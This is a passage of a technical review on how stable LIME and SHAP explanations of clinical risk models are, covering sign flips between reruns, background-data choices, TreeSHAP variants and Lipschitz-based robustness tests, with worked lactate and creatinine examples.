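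The comparison with SHAP suggests that flips were fairly rare, because LIME and SHAP gave the nodes-removed feature the same sign for 87.8% of patients. If that comparison used one LIME run per patient, which the paper doesn't specify, the less common sign would have appeared in at most about 12% of runs on average, since more flips would have produced more mismatches. But the box plots for five randomly chosen patients suggest frequent flips. The paper describes the inconsistent cases as boxes that cross zero, and a box normally spans the middle half of the values, so each sign would have appeared in at least a quarter of those runs.

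Reporting the share of runs with each sign would have settled this. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) defines a similar measure, *unidirectionality*. For each feature, it divides the difference between the number of positive and negative signs by the number of runs, then averages over the features. A split of 99 to 1 gives 0.98, and a split of 70 to 30 gives 0.4. Extra runs make the estimate more precise, and a feature whose sign rarely flips still scores close to 1.

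The 100-run test also checks only the sign of an attribution, not its size. An attribution that varied between +1 and +20 points would pass, while one that varied between −0.1 and +0.1 would fail, although a clinician could safely ignore variation that small.

### The 95.4% agreement with SHAP

Jansen and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP agreed in 95.4% of instances. This figure is the mean of the six rates in the table's last column, so an instance here is one feature for one patient. The two methods gave the feature "nodes removed" opposite signs for about one patient in eight.

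The methods agreed on every feature for between 72.6% and 87.8% of patients, which is lower than the 95.4% average of the six agreement rates. The upper limit is the lowest of the six rates. The lower limit assumes that no patient had more than one disagreement, in which case the six disagreement rates add up to 27.4% of patients.

For age, the mismatches fell mainly between about 65 and 68 years. The paper suggests that these mismatches can reveal a "turning point", where age goes from favouring survival to favouring death in the model. LIME's grouping of values into ranges may partly explain the mismatches, because its sign tends to change at a range boundary, while SHAP's can change at any age. Patients whose ages fall between the points where the two methods change sign would get opposite signs.

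### Why the sign changes

Random sampling affects every feature, but it flips the sign only when the attribution is close to zero. Suppose LIME uses its default 5,000 artificial patients, a quarter of them in the real patient's range for each feature, and their predicted risks scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If they all have equal weight, the standard error of an attribution is about

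15 / √(5,000 × ¼ × ¾) ≈ 0.5 points.

An attribution that would settle at 3 points with unlimited samples will practically never change sign. One that would settle at 1 point will have the wrong sign in about 2% of runs, so it will fail the 100-run test roughly nine times in ten. One that would settle at a quarter of a point will have the wrong sign in about 30% of runs.

The breast cancer results fit this pattern. SHAP ranked age as the most important feature globally and nodes removed as the least important. Conti and colleagues also found that the attributions of lower-ranked features overlapped more from run to run.

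Some sign flips are harmless. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that if the model doesn't use a feature, LIME gives that feature a weight of zero plus sampling noise. The weight's sign is therefore random, and the feature would almost always fail the 100-run test, even though an attribution close to zero is correct.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that LIME has more difficulty with numerical features because sorting them into ranges loses information. This could explain why whether a patient had 1 or 16 nodes removed made little difference to the weights. Sorting can't explain the flips on its own, because a patient stays in the same range on every run, and age is also numerical. But it can bring weights closer to zero. For example, if risk rises steadily with tumour size, patients in the middle ranges will get small weights because LIME compares their range with the other three. LIME also draws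 a new value within a range for each artificial patient, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) identifies as an extra source of randomness.

The amount of variation also depends on the patient and the data. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, which Jansen and colleagues cite on the causes of this variation, ran LIME 100 times on one point from each of six regions of an artificial dataset whose important features were known. In some regions, LIME mostly picked features that separated the regions from one another and missed those that determined the outcome within them. For one of these points, sampling ten times closer recovered the right features, whereas rerunning LIME with the original settings would have repeated much the same mistake.

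The same paper also reports 50 runs on each of two records from a criminal-justice dataset. The explanations varied little, and the paper concludes that they are trustworthy. Two records are weak evidence for a whole dataset. In the breast cancer study, 45% of patients did not have a consistent sign for tumour size, yet two patients picked at random would both have had one 30% of the time.

### Reducing or reporting the variation

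The simplest remedy is to draw more artificial patients. Four times as many will halve the noise, but they also require four times as many model predictions. The number needed differs from one instance to the next. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate it, for features that are switched on or off with equal probability, as

*N* ≈ 4*s*²*z*² / (π̄*W*²),

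where *W* is the desired width of the uncertainty interval, *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, π̄ is the average weight of the artificial records and *s*² is the error of the linear fit. Instances that a linear model fits badly need more samples. On images of handwritten digits, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones. A setting that is adequate for one patient may therefore be much too low for another. No number of samples will give a stable sign to a feature whose true weight is zero.

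Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but that explanation still comes from one arbitrary sample, so the sign of a feature's weight can look stable even if it would flip with another seed.

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME, fits its linear model to a cluster of real training patients similar to the one being explained, instead of to random samples. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, warn that DLIME may describe the original model badly where there are few training patients. This could be a problem for patients with unusual combinations of measurements.

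Visani and colleagues instead propose two indices, each from 0 to 100, that show users when LIME is unstable. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap, averaged over the features. In their credit-scoring example, ten LIME runs and both indices took about ten seconds on a laptop. At that speed, running the same check on every patient in the breast cancer test set would take about 26 hours.

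Neither index would have done much to reveal the sign flips in the breast cancer study. LIME gave weights to all six features, so the VSI would be 100 for every patient. The CSI can also be high when signs flip, because the intervals around a negative and a positive weight can overlap, as −3 to +1 and −0.5 to +3.5 do. If the confidence intervals are accurate, those from two independent runs overlap about 99% of the time, even for a feature whose true weight is zero.

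Changing LIME's settings to make it more stable can make it less local. *OptiLIME* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, therefore looks for the most stable settings that still give a relevant local explanation. It measures stability with the two indices and fit with *R*². Changing the type of explanation involves a similar trade-off. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that linear explanations were very stable but too simple, while more flexible ones could fit the model better but vary more between runs.

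BayesLIME, from Slack and colleagues, reports the variation without reducing it. When both methods use the same weights for the artificial patients, its central estimates equal LIME's attributions, but each comes with a 95% credible interval. An interval from −0.9 to +1.1 points for nodes removed would show a clinician that the direction was still uncertain. Slack and colleagues calculated intervals from 100 samples and checked them against estimates from 10,000. On criminal-justice, credit and image data, the intervals contained those estimates between 91% and 97% of the time. Their main stability result, an average improvement of 53%, concerns similar inputs, so it doesn't measure agreement between reruns.

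These intervals show how far an attribution may be from the value LIME would reach with many more samples, but not whether that value describes the model well. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* that such methods omit the uncertainty that arises when the boundary between the model's two predicted classes is complicated near the patient.

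LINEX, from Dhurandhar and colleagues, removes features with unstable signs. In its simplest form, it resamples the artificial patients into two sets and fits a linear model to each. If a feature's two weights have opposite signs, LINEX sets its attribution to zero. If they have the same sign, it keeps the weight closer to zero. This prevents some contradictory explanations, but a clinician who sees a zero can't tell whether the feature had no effect or an inconsistent one. Keeping the smaller weight can also understate a real effect.

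### Newer tests on health data

The stabilised methods did well in a direct comparison by Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*. The researchers used diabetes records from the US Virgin Islands (763 patients) and Guam (523), and two survey datasets on depression in Indian students. For each dataset, they explained two models' predictions for 40 randomly chosen people, repeated the explanations five times and compared the top three features using the Jaccard index.

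| Method | Change from ordinary LIME | Average overlap, diabetes data | Average overlap, student data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | None | 0.79–0.89 | 0.83–0.92 |
| S-LIME | Chooses the number of samples with a statistical test | 0.94–0.97 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BayLIME | Adds prior knowledge to the linear fit | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| DLIME | Uses real patients from a cluster | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ITL-LIME | Adds real people from a larger, related dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |

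LIME's lowest average top-three overlap was 0.79, which means that at least one of the top three features changed in up to 43% of comparisons. The overlap score ignores signs, so the sign flips that Jansen and colleagues counted would not lower it.

On average, DLIME did not show the expected loss of accuracy. On the diabetes data, its linear models reproduced the predictive model's yes-or-no answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.63 to 0.67, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 for LIME. So DLIME could select the same three features every time and still describe the model imperfectly. ITL-LIME usually scored higher, at 0.66 to 0.70, but it needs a related dataset to draw on, which for the diabetes patients was 96,738 records from the mainland United States.

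LINEX's results varied between datasets. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that it raised unidirectionality from 0.65 to 0.80 on a small dataset of flower measurements. On a survey of medical spending, LIME already scored 0.98 and LINEX did no better.

Results from one model or type of record may not carry over to another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used the VSI to test explanations of predictions from event logs, which list the steps in each case of a process. LIME tended to be less stable on datasets with more steps per case on average, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (Miok, Klemen and colleagues, 2025) lists instability between runs among LIME's problems, but its experiments on hospital discharge summaries did not repeat the explanations to measure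 it.

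## Rerunning SHAP on an unchanged model and patient

SHAP explanations can also change between reruns if the program draws new background patients or feature subsets. Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens on four tabular datasets. Only one, Diabetes, is medical. It covers 392 women of Pima Indian heritage, and the models predict who will develop diabetes from eight features such as glucose, age and body mass index. The others are German Credit (988 loan applicants), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers) and ACS Income (45,960 people from a US census survey).

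The researchers trained five kinds of model on each dataset: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks. One of the networks, the FT-Transformer, combines the features through attention, the mechanism behind language models. The researchers explained each prediction in a test set five times with Kernel SHAP, drawing 100 new background rows for each run, a sample size often used in SHAP's tutorials. They compared every pair of runs, which gave ten comparisons per person, or 790 per model for the 79 people in the Diabetes test set.

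### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

Two explanations of the same patient can differ because training produced a different model or because the explanation program drew different samples. To compare these causes, Hwang and colleagues first kept the trained model and changed the explainer seed, the random seed that controls the choice of background rows. They then kept the explainer's settings and changed the model seed, which controls training. The model seed generally caused more disagreement than the explainer seed on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones. The results below all come from changing the explainer seed, and a later section covers retraining.

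The two seeds don't completely separate the sources of variation. On German Credit, Kernel SHAP used only a small share of the feature subsets, and the explainer seed didn't control which ones. When the researchers kept the background data fixed by using the entire training set, the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, probably because the subsets differed. The other three datasets have ten features or fewer, so Kernel SHAP could use every subset.

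They also changed only one seed at a time, so the experiment can't show whether some of the retrained models would have had steadier explanations than others.

### How much disagreement is a lot

A distance of 0.05 between two explanations is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues therefore built two randomised reference models with adjustable settings, and took the lowest average disagreement over a range of settings as the threshold.

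For Euclidean distance, the reference model divides a fixed total *T* at random among *n* features. On average, a share ρ of the total goes to a leading group of *r* features. The expected squared distance between two such explanations is

2*T*² / (κ + 1) × [1 − ρ²/*r* − (1 − ρ)²/(*n* − *r*)],

where a larger κ keeps the random divisions closer to their average. The researchers set *T* to 0.4, or 40 percentage points of risk, and varied ρ from 0.6 to 0.8 and κ from 5 to 15. For Diabetes, with eight features and a leading group of two, the reference distances run from about 12 to 21 percentage points.

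For rankings, the reference model starts with one ordering of the features and randomly draws two variants of it. The probability of drawing a given variant is proportional to *q*ᵐ, where *m* is the number of feature pairs whose order is reversed from the original and *q* is between 0.3 and 0.5.

The share of comparisons above the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0% on every dataset, but for the FT-Transformer on Diabetes, 30% exceeded the threshold for top-three lists. Hwang and colleagues call this an "illusion of stability".

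Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds, though. On Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a Euclidean threshold of 12.5 points. Explanations from 100 random background rows were, on average, only 0.6 to 1.0 points from those that used the whole training set, so an explanation would have to be off by more than ten times the usual amount to exceed the threshold. The top-three threshold is much easier to exceed. It is about 0.3 on German Credit, and replacing one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.5, so any replacement exceeds it.

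The 30% figure also does not mean that SHAP was less stable than the reference model. Even at *q* = 0.3, the reference model's mildest setting, two scrambled copies have different top threes about 57% of the time. A separate score for each person supports this. For the median applicant in German Credit, the reference model had a 68% chance of producing at least as much disagreement as SHAP did. The researchers also chose *q* to roughly match the variation they had observed, so the reference is not an independent standard.

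In 30% of comparisons, two runs for the same patient gave different top three features. If the rankings had been random, about 98% of comparisons would have differed.

### Changes in the leading feature

A change in the top three may only mean that the third and fourth features swapped places. The table shows how often the top-ranked feature changed for the FT-Transformer with random background rows.

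| Dataset | People tested | Run pairs with a different top three | Run pairs with a different leading feature | People whose leading feature changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On Diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs came first in about 96% to 97% of individual runs. The changes were concentrated in a few patients. The 11.4% whose leading feature changed were nine people out of 79, and the other 70 had the same leading feature in every run. All 47 disagreements among the 790 pairs of runs therefore came from those nine people, and about half of their pairs disagreed. Testing one randomly chosen patient would have missed the problem 89% of the time.

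Five runs can also be too few to show that a patient's explanation is unstable. If the patient's leading feature changes in one run out of ten, all five runs will still give the same leading feature 59% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a second medical dataset, with 278 features from patients assessed for irregular heart rhythms. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, and the top feature changed at least once for more than half of the 84 patients. Kernel SHAP could sample only a tiny fraction of the possible feature subsets, and it gave nonzero attributions to only ten features per run. The lists of ten from two runs had an average Jaccard index of about 0.35. The SHAP software now keeps ten features by default when running Kernel SHAP, so a hospital model with dozens of laboratory values could have a similar problem. The experiment doesn't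 show how much of the instability came from the number of features, because the data and models also differed from those in the larger experiment.

### Close attributions and confident predictions

Features with similar attributions can easily swap ranks between runs. Suppose one run gives four features +9, +6, +3.1 and +3.0 points, and the next gives the same features +9, +6, +3.0 and +3.1. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is only 0.14 points, but a display that shows the top three features will list a different third feature.

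Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether a ranking is settled or could be sampling noise. If the top two attributions are Δ apart, each has standard error σ, and no third feature is close, the p-value for the leading feature is

2 × [1 − Φ(Δ / (σ√2))].

If each feature's attribution has a standard error of 1 point, a lead of 4 points gives a p-value of 0.005, and a lead of half a point gives 0.72. To pass the test at the 10% level, the leading feature must be about 2.3 standard errors ahead. Goldwasser and Hooker also wrote algorithms that keep sampling until the top features pass the test. These algorithms need a sequential test, because repeating an ordinary test after every batch of samples would eventually pass some rankings by chance. If two features have exactly the same true attribution, more sampling cannot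 establish which comes first.

Attributions can be close together even when the prediction is confident. German Credit applicant 187 had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, yet two runs gave top-three lists with no features in common. Over five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.4 to 8.4 points, and its rank from second to eleventh. This applicant is an extreme case. The reference model had a 0.2% chance of producing as much disagreement, and the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of five runs.

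Hwang and colleagues then compared confident predictions (at least 90% or at most 10%) with uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but for several models on Give Me Some Credit they varied more for confident ones, possibly because only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset got into serious difficulty. If the average predicted risk is 7% and one borrower's is 3%, the prediction counts as confident, but its ten attributions add up to only −4 points. Unless large positive and negative attributions cancel out, all ten will be small and close together. The same could happen with hospital deaths, which are also uncommon in most patient groups.

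The study offers little direct evidence on confident medical predictions. On the Diabetes dataset, it had no prediction probabilities for the FT-Transformer, and the other neural network made no confident predictions.

### Larger and compressed background data

Drawing more background rows reduces the noise. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training patients reduced the disagreement to roughly zero after rounding, for every method of choosing the rows. With eight features and 256 subsets, this takes about 80,000 model predictions per patient, fewer than the 100,000 or so that Give Me Some Credit needed with only 100 rows. The whole training set can therefore be a practical background for a small clinical dataset.

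An earlier study, *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), found the same effect in intensive care. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from vital signs and laboratory values. They explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions with DeepExplainer, a SHAP program for neural networks, and redrew the background data 100 times at each size. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of the SHAP values by 93% for creatinine, 87% for lactate and 81% for heart rate. Sampling theory predicts a cut of about 90%. They added up the variances over all admissions, so their results don't show whether a few patients accounted for most of the variation.

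They also report that features in the middle of the cohort ranking were less stable than those at either end. Part of this pattern comes from their method, which divided the ranking into quarters and compared which features each quarter contained. A feature can leave a middle quarter by moving up or down, but it can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

Choosing the rows more carefully helped less than Hwang and colleagues had reason to expect. Compress Then Explain (CTE) picks 100 training rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of run pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%. On Diabetes, the leading feature changed for 12 people with CTE and nine without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

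Reruns agreed far better when the background data were K-Means cluster centres, which the SHAP documentation suggests for large datasets. But these steadier explanations often differed from those that used the full training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-training-set result in 89% of comparisons with K-Means, 6% with random rows and 16% with CTE. Across all five kinds of model, the K-Means figure was between 78% and 90%.

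The earlier tree, which splits once on lactate, shows how this can happen. It predicts a risk of 30% above the threshold and 8% below it. If three of the ten patients in a cluster are above the threshold, the cluster's average prediction is 14.6%. K-Means replaces all ten patients with one centre, and if the centre's lactate is below the threshold, the program uses a prediction of 8% for the whole cluster. With this cluster as background, a patient with high lactate gets an attribution of +22 points instead of +15.4. Another run that puts the centre in nearly the same place will give +22 again. A linear model largely avoids the problem, because its prediction for a patient with average feature values equals its average prediction.

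The K-Means explanations may be correct for their own background, but a clinician who reads that a patient's risk is above average will probably assume the average is over real patients. The decision-tree comparison is the most reliable. For some neural networks, the model's output for the same person differed between the sampled and full-background runs, by as much as 22 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit, so the background may not explain the whole gap.

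### Exact SHAP values for tree models

For hospitals that use tree models, TreeSHAP removes the noise that comes from sampling subsets, because it calculates exact values without sampling. But the values are exact only for a particular set of background rows, and different rows will give different values. The same is true of other exact programs. The R package *kernelshap*, for example, returns exact values by default for up to eight features, but only "with respect to the selected background data".

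In the Diabetes experiment, Kernel SHAP could use all 256 subsets, so its explanations were exact for each set of 100 background rows. Changing the rows still changed the FT-Transformer's top three features in 30% of comparisons. For a tree model with the same background rows and output scale, interventional TreeSHAP should give the same values as Kernel SHAP with every subset, so it would vary in the same way when the rows change. That variation may be modest. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features from 100 random rows differed from those from the full background only 6% of the time.

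SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for interventional TreeSHAP. However, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) report in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that the software's estimates use at most 100, so supplying more may not help. Their algorithm, FastPD, processes the background rows once, before it explains any patients, which makes larger backgrounds practical for moderately deep trees.

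Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no separate background data, so its values don't change between reruns. XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for building tree models, use this version. But its attributions depend on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. Liu and colleagues prove that two trees with identical predictions for every patient can get different attributions when features are correlated, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion.

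Suppose the predicted risk is 30% if creatinine and urea are both high and 10% otherwise. Half the training patients have high creatinine, half have high urea, and 40% have both. One tree checks creatinine first and the other checks urea first. Both predict 30% for a patient with two high values, but path-dependent TreeSHAP explains that prediction differently:

| | Tree that checks creatinine first | Tree that checks urea first |
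|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +9 points | +3 points |
| Urea | +3 points | +9 points |

The difference arises when the program estimates risk from the creatinine value alone. In the first tree, it follows the high-creatinine branch, where 80% of training patients also have high urea, and gets an average risk of 26%. The second tree splits on urea first, so the program averages over all training patients, half of whom have high urea, and gets 20%. Interventional TreeSHAP, with the training patients as background, gives each feature +6 points in both trees.

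Users may not know which version they are using. By default, the SHAP software currently uses the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. For XGBoost classifiers, it explains log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities, which only the interventional version can explain. These choices don't cause variation between reruns, but they could lead two hospitals with the same model to give the same patient different explanations.

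### Fifty runs on each of fifty patients

Conti and colleagues, whose measure of overlap between two features' attributions appeared earlier, found no instability in SHAP on a diabetes dataset. Each person's SHAP attributions were the same to within decimal precision across 50 runs, so every pair of neighbouring features had the maximum separation of 1. For every person and all four kinds of model they tested, more of the ranking was reliable under SHAP than under LIME.

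The two studies probably differ because Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run, while Conti and colleagues gave SHAP and LIME the same background dataset and apparently kept it for all 50 runs. If this dataset also has eight features, the SHAP software's default of 2,064 samples is enough to cover all 256 subsets, so nothing would vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues also saw the disagreement disappear once the background stopped changing. A hospital that stores one set of background rows with its model will get repeatable explanations in this setting, but they will still depend on which rows it stored.

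SHAP's attributions varied between runs on the Heart Disease dataset. This dataset usually has 13 features, which form 8,192 subsets, and the default budget covers only about a quarter of them. Using fewer than 50 runs made little difference to the measured separation between features, but on another dataset five runs made the features look more separate than they were.

To count the clearly separated features at the top of each ranking, Conti and colleagues required a separation of at least 0.9 between them. If the attributions follow bell curves with equal spread, two such features are at least 2.7 standard deviations apart and will swap places in at most about 3% of runs. The count stops at the first feature that is too close to one above it, so a patient whose top two features are too close gets a count of one, even if the rest of the ranking is clearly separated.

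As a check, they gave the features random scores and counted again. With the random forest on Heart Disease, SHAP's count was no higher than the random count for eight of the 50 people (16%).

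## Similar patients who receive different explanations

Storing the background data and fixing the random seed make one patient's explanation repeatable, but another patient with almost the same measurements may still get a very different explanation. Clinicians are likely to notice, because they compare patients and watch each patient's record change slightly from hour to hour.

### The local Lipschitz test

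The usual test of neighbour stability comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It uses the Lipschitz constant, a measure from calculus of how steeply a function can change, and applies it to the explanation. For a patient *x* and a neighbour *x*′, the test divides the distance between their explanations by the distance between their records:

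ratio = ‖α(*x*) − α(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

The patient's score is the largest ratio among neighbours within a chosen radius. A high score means some small change in the record would change the explanation a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare only nearby inputs because they see no reason why very different inputs should have similar explanations.

They give two ways to find the largest ratio. In the search-based version, a program alters the patient's values slightly, explains the altered record, and uses the result to choose the next alteration. They allowed 200 evaluations per point, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer. Such a short search can miss the neighbour with the largest ratio and so underestimate the maximum. The sample-based version compares the patient only with real records in the test set. It suits categorical features such as sex, which can't be altered slightly,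 and they used it on a criminal-justice dataset with about 600 test records.

In their main tabular experiment, they trained a random forest on each of several public datasets and ran the search-based test on LIME and SHAP explanations for 100 to 200 test points per dataset. Across all their experiments, including some on images, they concluded that most explanation methods are not robust to small changes in the input. LIME and SHAP were less robust than methods that use a neural network's gradients. They compared methods with one another and did not set a general threshold for an acceptable score.

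When a method samples at random, the test also measures noise between reruns. If each LIME attribution has a standard error of 0.5 points, as in the earlier calculation, two runs for the same patient typically differ by about 0.7 points on each feature. For two neighbours only 0.01 units apart, that noise alone gives a ratio of about 70, and searching for the maximum ratio will tend to select the noisiest comparison. A fair test would use the same artificial patients for both neighbours or average many runs for each.

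### One patient's score does not carry over to another

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death, or 40% if lactate is at least 4 mmol/L, and ignores every other feature. If 20% of the background patients are at or above the cut-off, the average prediction is 16%. A patient with a lactate of 4.1 has a predicted risk of 40%, so lactate's Shapley value is +24 points. A patient with a lactate of 3.9 has a predicted risk of 10%, so the Shapley value is −6 points. The Shapley values differ by 30 points and the lactate levels by 0.2 mmol/L, a ratio of 150. Around a patient with a lactate of 1.5, small changes in lactate don't change the explanation, so the ratio is 0.

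The largest ratio depends on the patient and the radius. The table gives it, in percentage points per mmol/L, for three patients under this model.

| Patient's lactate | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 3.9 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The patient at 3.9 scores 300, because a neighbour at exactly 4.0 has the higher risk and is only 0.1 away. For a patient at exactly 4.0, the ratio has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the neighbour below the cut-off gets closer.

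A team that tested only the patient at 1.5, with a radius of 0.5, would report perfect stability however many neighbours it checked, and would learn nothing about the patient at 3.9. The definition that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use allows for such differences. It requires every point to have a radius and a constant, both of which they note depend on the point, and it doesn't require any relationship between different patients' constants.

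In real datasets, too, explanations are stable for some cases and unstable for others. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, combined the feature rankings from three explanation methods for neural networks and tested the result on eight public tabular datasets. They made 100 slightly altered copies of each test record, then averaged the rank correlation between the original's explanation and those of the copies. On a cancer dataset with 50 test records, 26% scored below 0.80, their default threshold for a robust explanation. The share was about 28% to 30% on datasets of bank customers, credit applicants and census respondents.

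Vascotto and colleagues also found that records close to each other tend to have similar scores, and they use this to check new records. If a record passes the test itself but the scores of its nearest neighbours predict a failure, they label it uncertain, as they did for 12% of the cancer records. A team can therefore judge the stability of a new patient's explanation partly from similar patients, but only if it has already tested many patients.

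Generalising from one explanation is also risky in other ways. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) explained a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48, which suggests that more positive words should get at least that much. Only 3.1% did. To cover 90% of those words, the predicted range had to run from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to be of much use.

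### The exception for linear models

For a linear model with independent filling, the background mean cancels when one patient's Shapley values are subtracted from another's, so each attribution differs by the coefficient times the difference in that feature. Suppose the model adds 4 points of risk per mmol/L of lactate, 5 per mg/dL of creatinine and 0.4 per year of age. A neighbour who differs only in creatinine gives a ratio of 5, and no neighbour can give a higher one. This maximum is the same for every patient and every radius, so one search-based test would be enough for the whole population, and even that is unnecessary because the maximum is the largest coefficient.

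Few clinical models qualify. Logistic regression is linear in log-odds, but if the explanation is in percentage points, the slope varies between patients.

How much explanations differ between similar patients also depends on the explanation method. In the earlier linear example, the two patients' creatinine values, 1.69 and 1.71, fell on either side of a LIME range boundary. For these patients, the ratio is 630 with LIME and 5 with SHAP. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show LIME giving stable explanations of a linear classifier at a few plotted points, but so few points can easily miss such a boundary.

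### Explainer astuteness

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, replace the single patient with a probability over pairs of patients. They call it *explainer astuteness*:

astuteness = P( ‖α(*x*) − α(*x*′)‖ ≤ λ‖*x* − *x*′‖, given that ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ *r* ).

Astuteness is the probability that two randomly chosen patients within a distance *r* of each other have a ratio of at most λ. It ranges from 0, when no such pair meets this limit, to 1, when all do.

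In the lactate model with *r* = 0.5 and λ = 50, a pair fails whenever one patient is above the cut-off and the other is below it. If 2% of close pairs fail, astuteness is 0.98. This average describes the population accurately, but the failure rate can be much higher for an individual patient. If the neighbours of the patient at 3.9 are spread evenly between 3.4 and 4.4, 40% of that patient's pairs fail.

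Astuteness also counts pairs rather than individual patients, so patients with common records influence it more. Suppose 900 patients all resemble one another, and 100 with a rarer condition resemble only each other. The common group forms 404,550 close pairs and the rare group 4,950. If every pair in the rare group failed and every other pair passed, astuteness would be 98.8%, although one patient in ten had unstable explanations. A patient with nobody within the radius would not count at all.

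Depending on the radius, patients who count as "close" can still differ considerably. Khan and colleagues set *r* to the median distance between training points, partly so that enough pairs would qualify, which means that half of all pairs count as close. With 30 independent, normally distributed features on a common scale, two records at that distance differ by about 1.4 standard deviations on a typical feature, and few clinicians would call those patients nearly the same.

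Astuteness is also hard to compare between methods because λ depends on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by ten would raise astuteness without changing any rankings. Khan and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on four public datasets using the same range of λ. LIME was more astute on all four datasets when the model was a neural network, while SHAP was more astute on three when the model was logistic regression. Differences in the size of the two methods' attributions may explain part of these results.

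### A guarantee for SHAP and its hidden assumption

Khan and colleagues prove that SHAP explanations are stable if the model itself is smooth. Suppose that, for a share of at least 1 − *a* of close pairs, the model's two predictions differ by no more than *L* times the distance between the records. Then SHAP's astuteness is at least 1 − *b* for

λ = 2√*n* × *L*,

where *n* is the number of features and *b* is at least as large as *a*. The proof has four steps.

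1. A Shapley value is a weighted average of changes in the prediction when the program reveals a feature, and the weights add up to 1.
2. Subtract one patient's Shapley value from the other's. For each set of known features, this leaves two gaps between the patients' predictions, one with the feature revealed and one with it hidden.
3. Hiding the same features in both records cannot move them further apart. If the model is smooth on these partly hidden records, each gap is at most *L* times the distance between the patients. The attributions therefore differ by at most 2*L* times that distance.
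4. The same limit applies to all *n* features, and combining them into one Euclidean distance multiplies it by at most √*n*.

The guarantee is often loose. For the linear model above, *L* is √(4² + 5² + 0.4²), or about 6.4, so λ is about 22, although the true maximum ratio is 5. Khan and colleagues compared the guarantee with measured astuteness by averaging each over a range of λ. For a small neural network that classified rice grains, the guaranteed average was 0.80 and the measured average was 0.96. For a support vector machine on simulated data, the figures were 0.18 and 0.95. They used no clinical datasets and tested no tree models, whose predictions jump at every split.

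The third step contains the most important assumption. Khan and colleagues hide a feature by setting it to zero, and we can learn little from real patients' records about how smooth the model is on records full of zeros. They acknowledge that the theorem needs a data distribution that includes these masked records. But their supporting lemma counts a masked record as a violation of smoothness only if the unmasked original was one, so it overlooks models that are smooth on real records and erratic on masked ones.

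Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every real patient, but 50% when urea is zero and creatinine is at least 3 mg/dL. No real patient has a urea of zero, so *L* is zero among real patients, and the guarantee seems to imply identical explanations. But suppose two patients have the same urea and creatinine of 2.9 and 3.1 mg/dL. When SHAP sets urea to zero, the model predicts 10% for the first patient and 50% for the second. SHAP therefore gives the first patient zero for both features, and the second +20 points for creatinine and −20 for urea. The ratio is about 141, even though both patients have a predicted risk of 10%.

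A trained model is unlikely to be this extreme, but training does little to control its predictions for records that no patient has. Filling in absent values from background patients makes extreme cases less likely than filling them in with zeros does, but doesn't rule them out.

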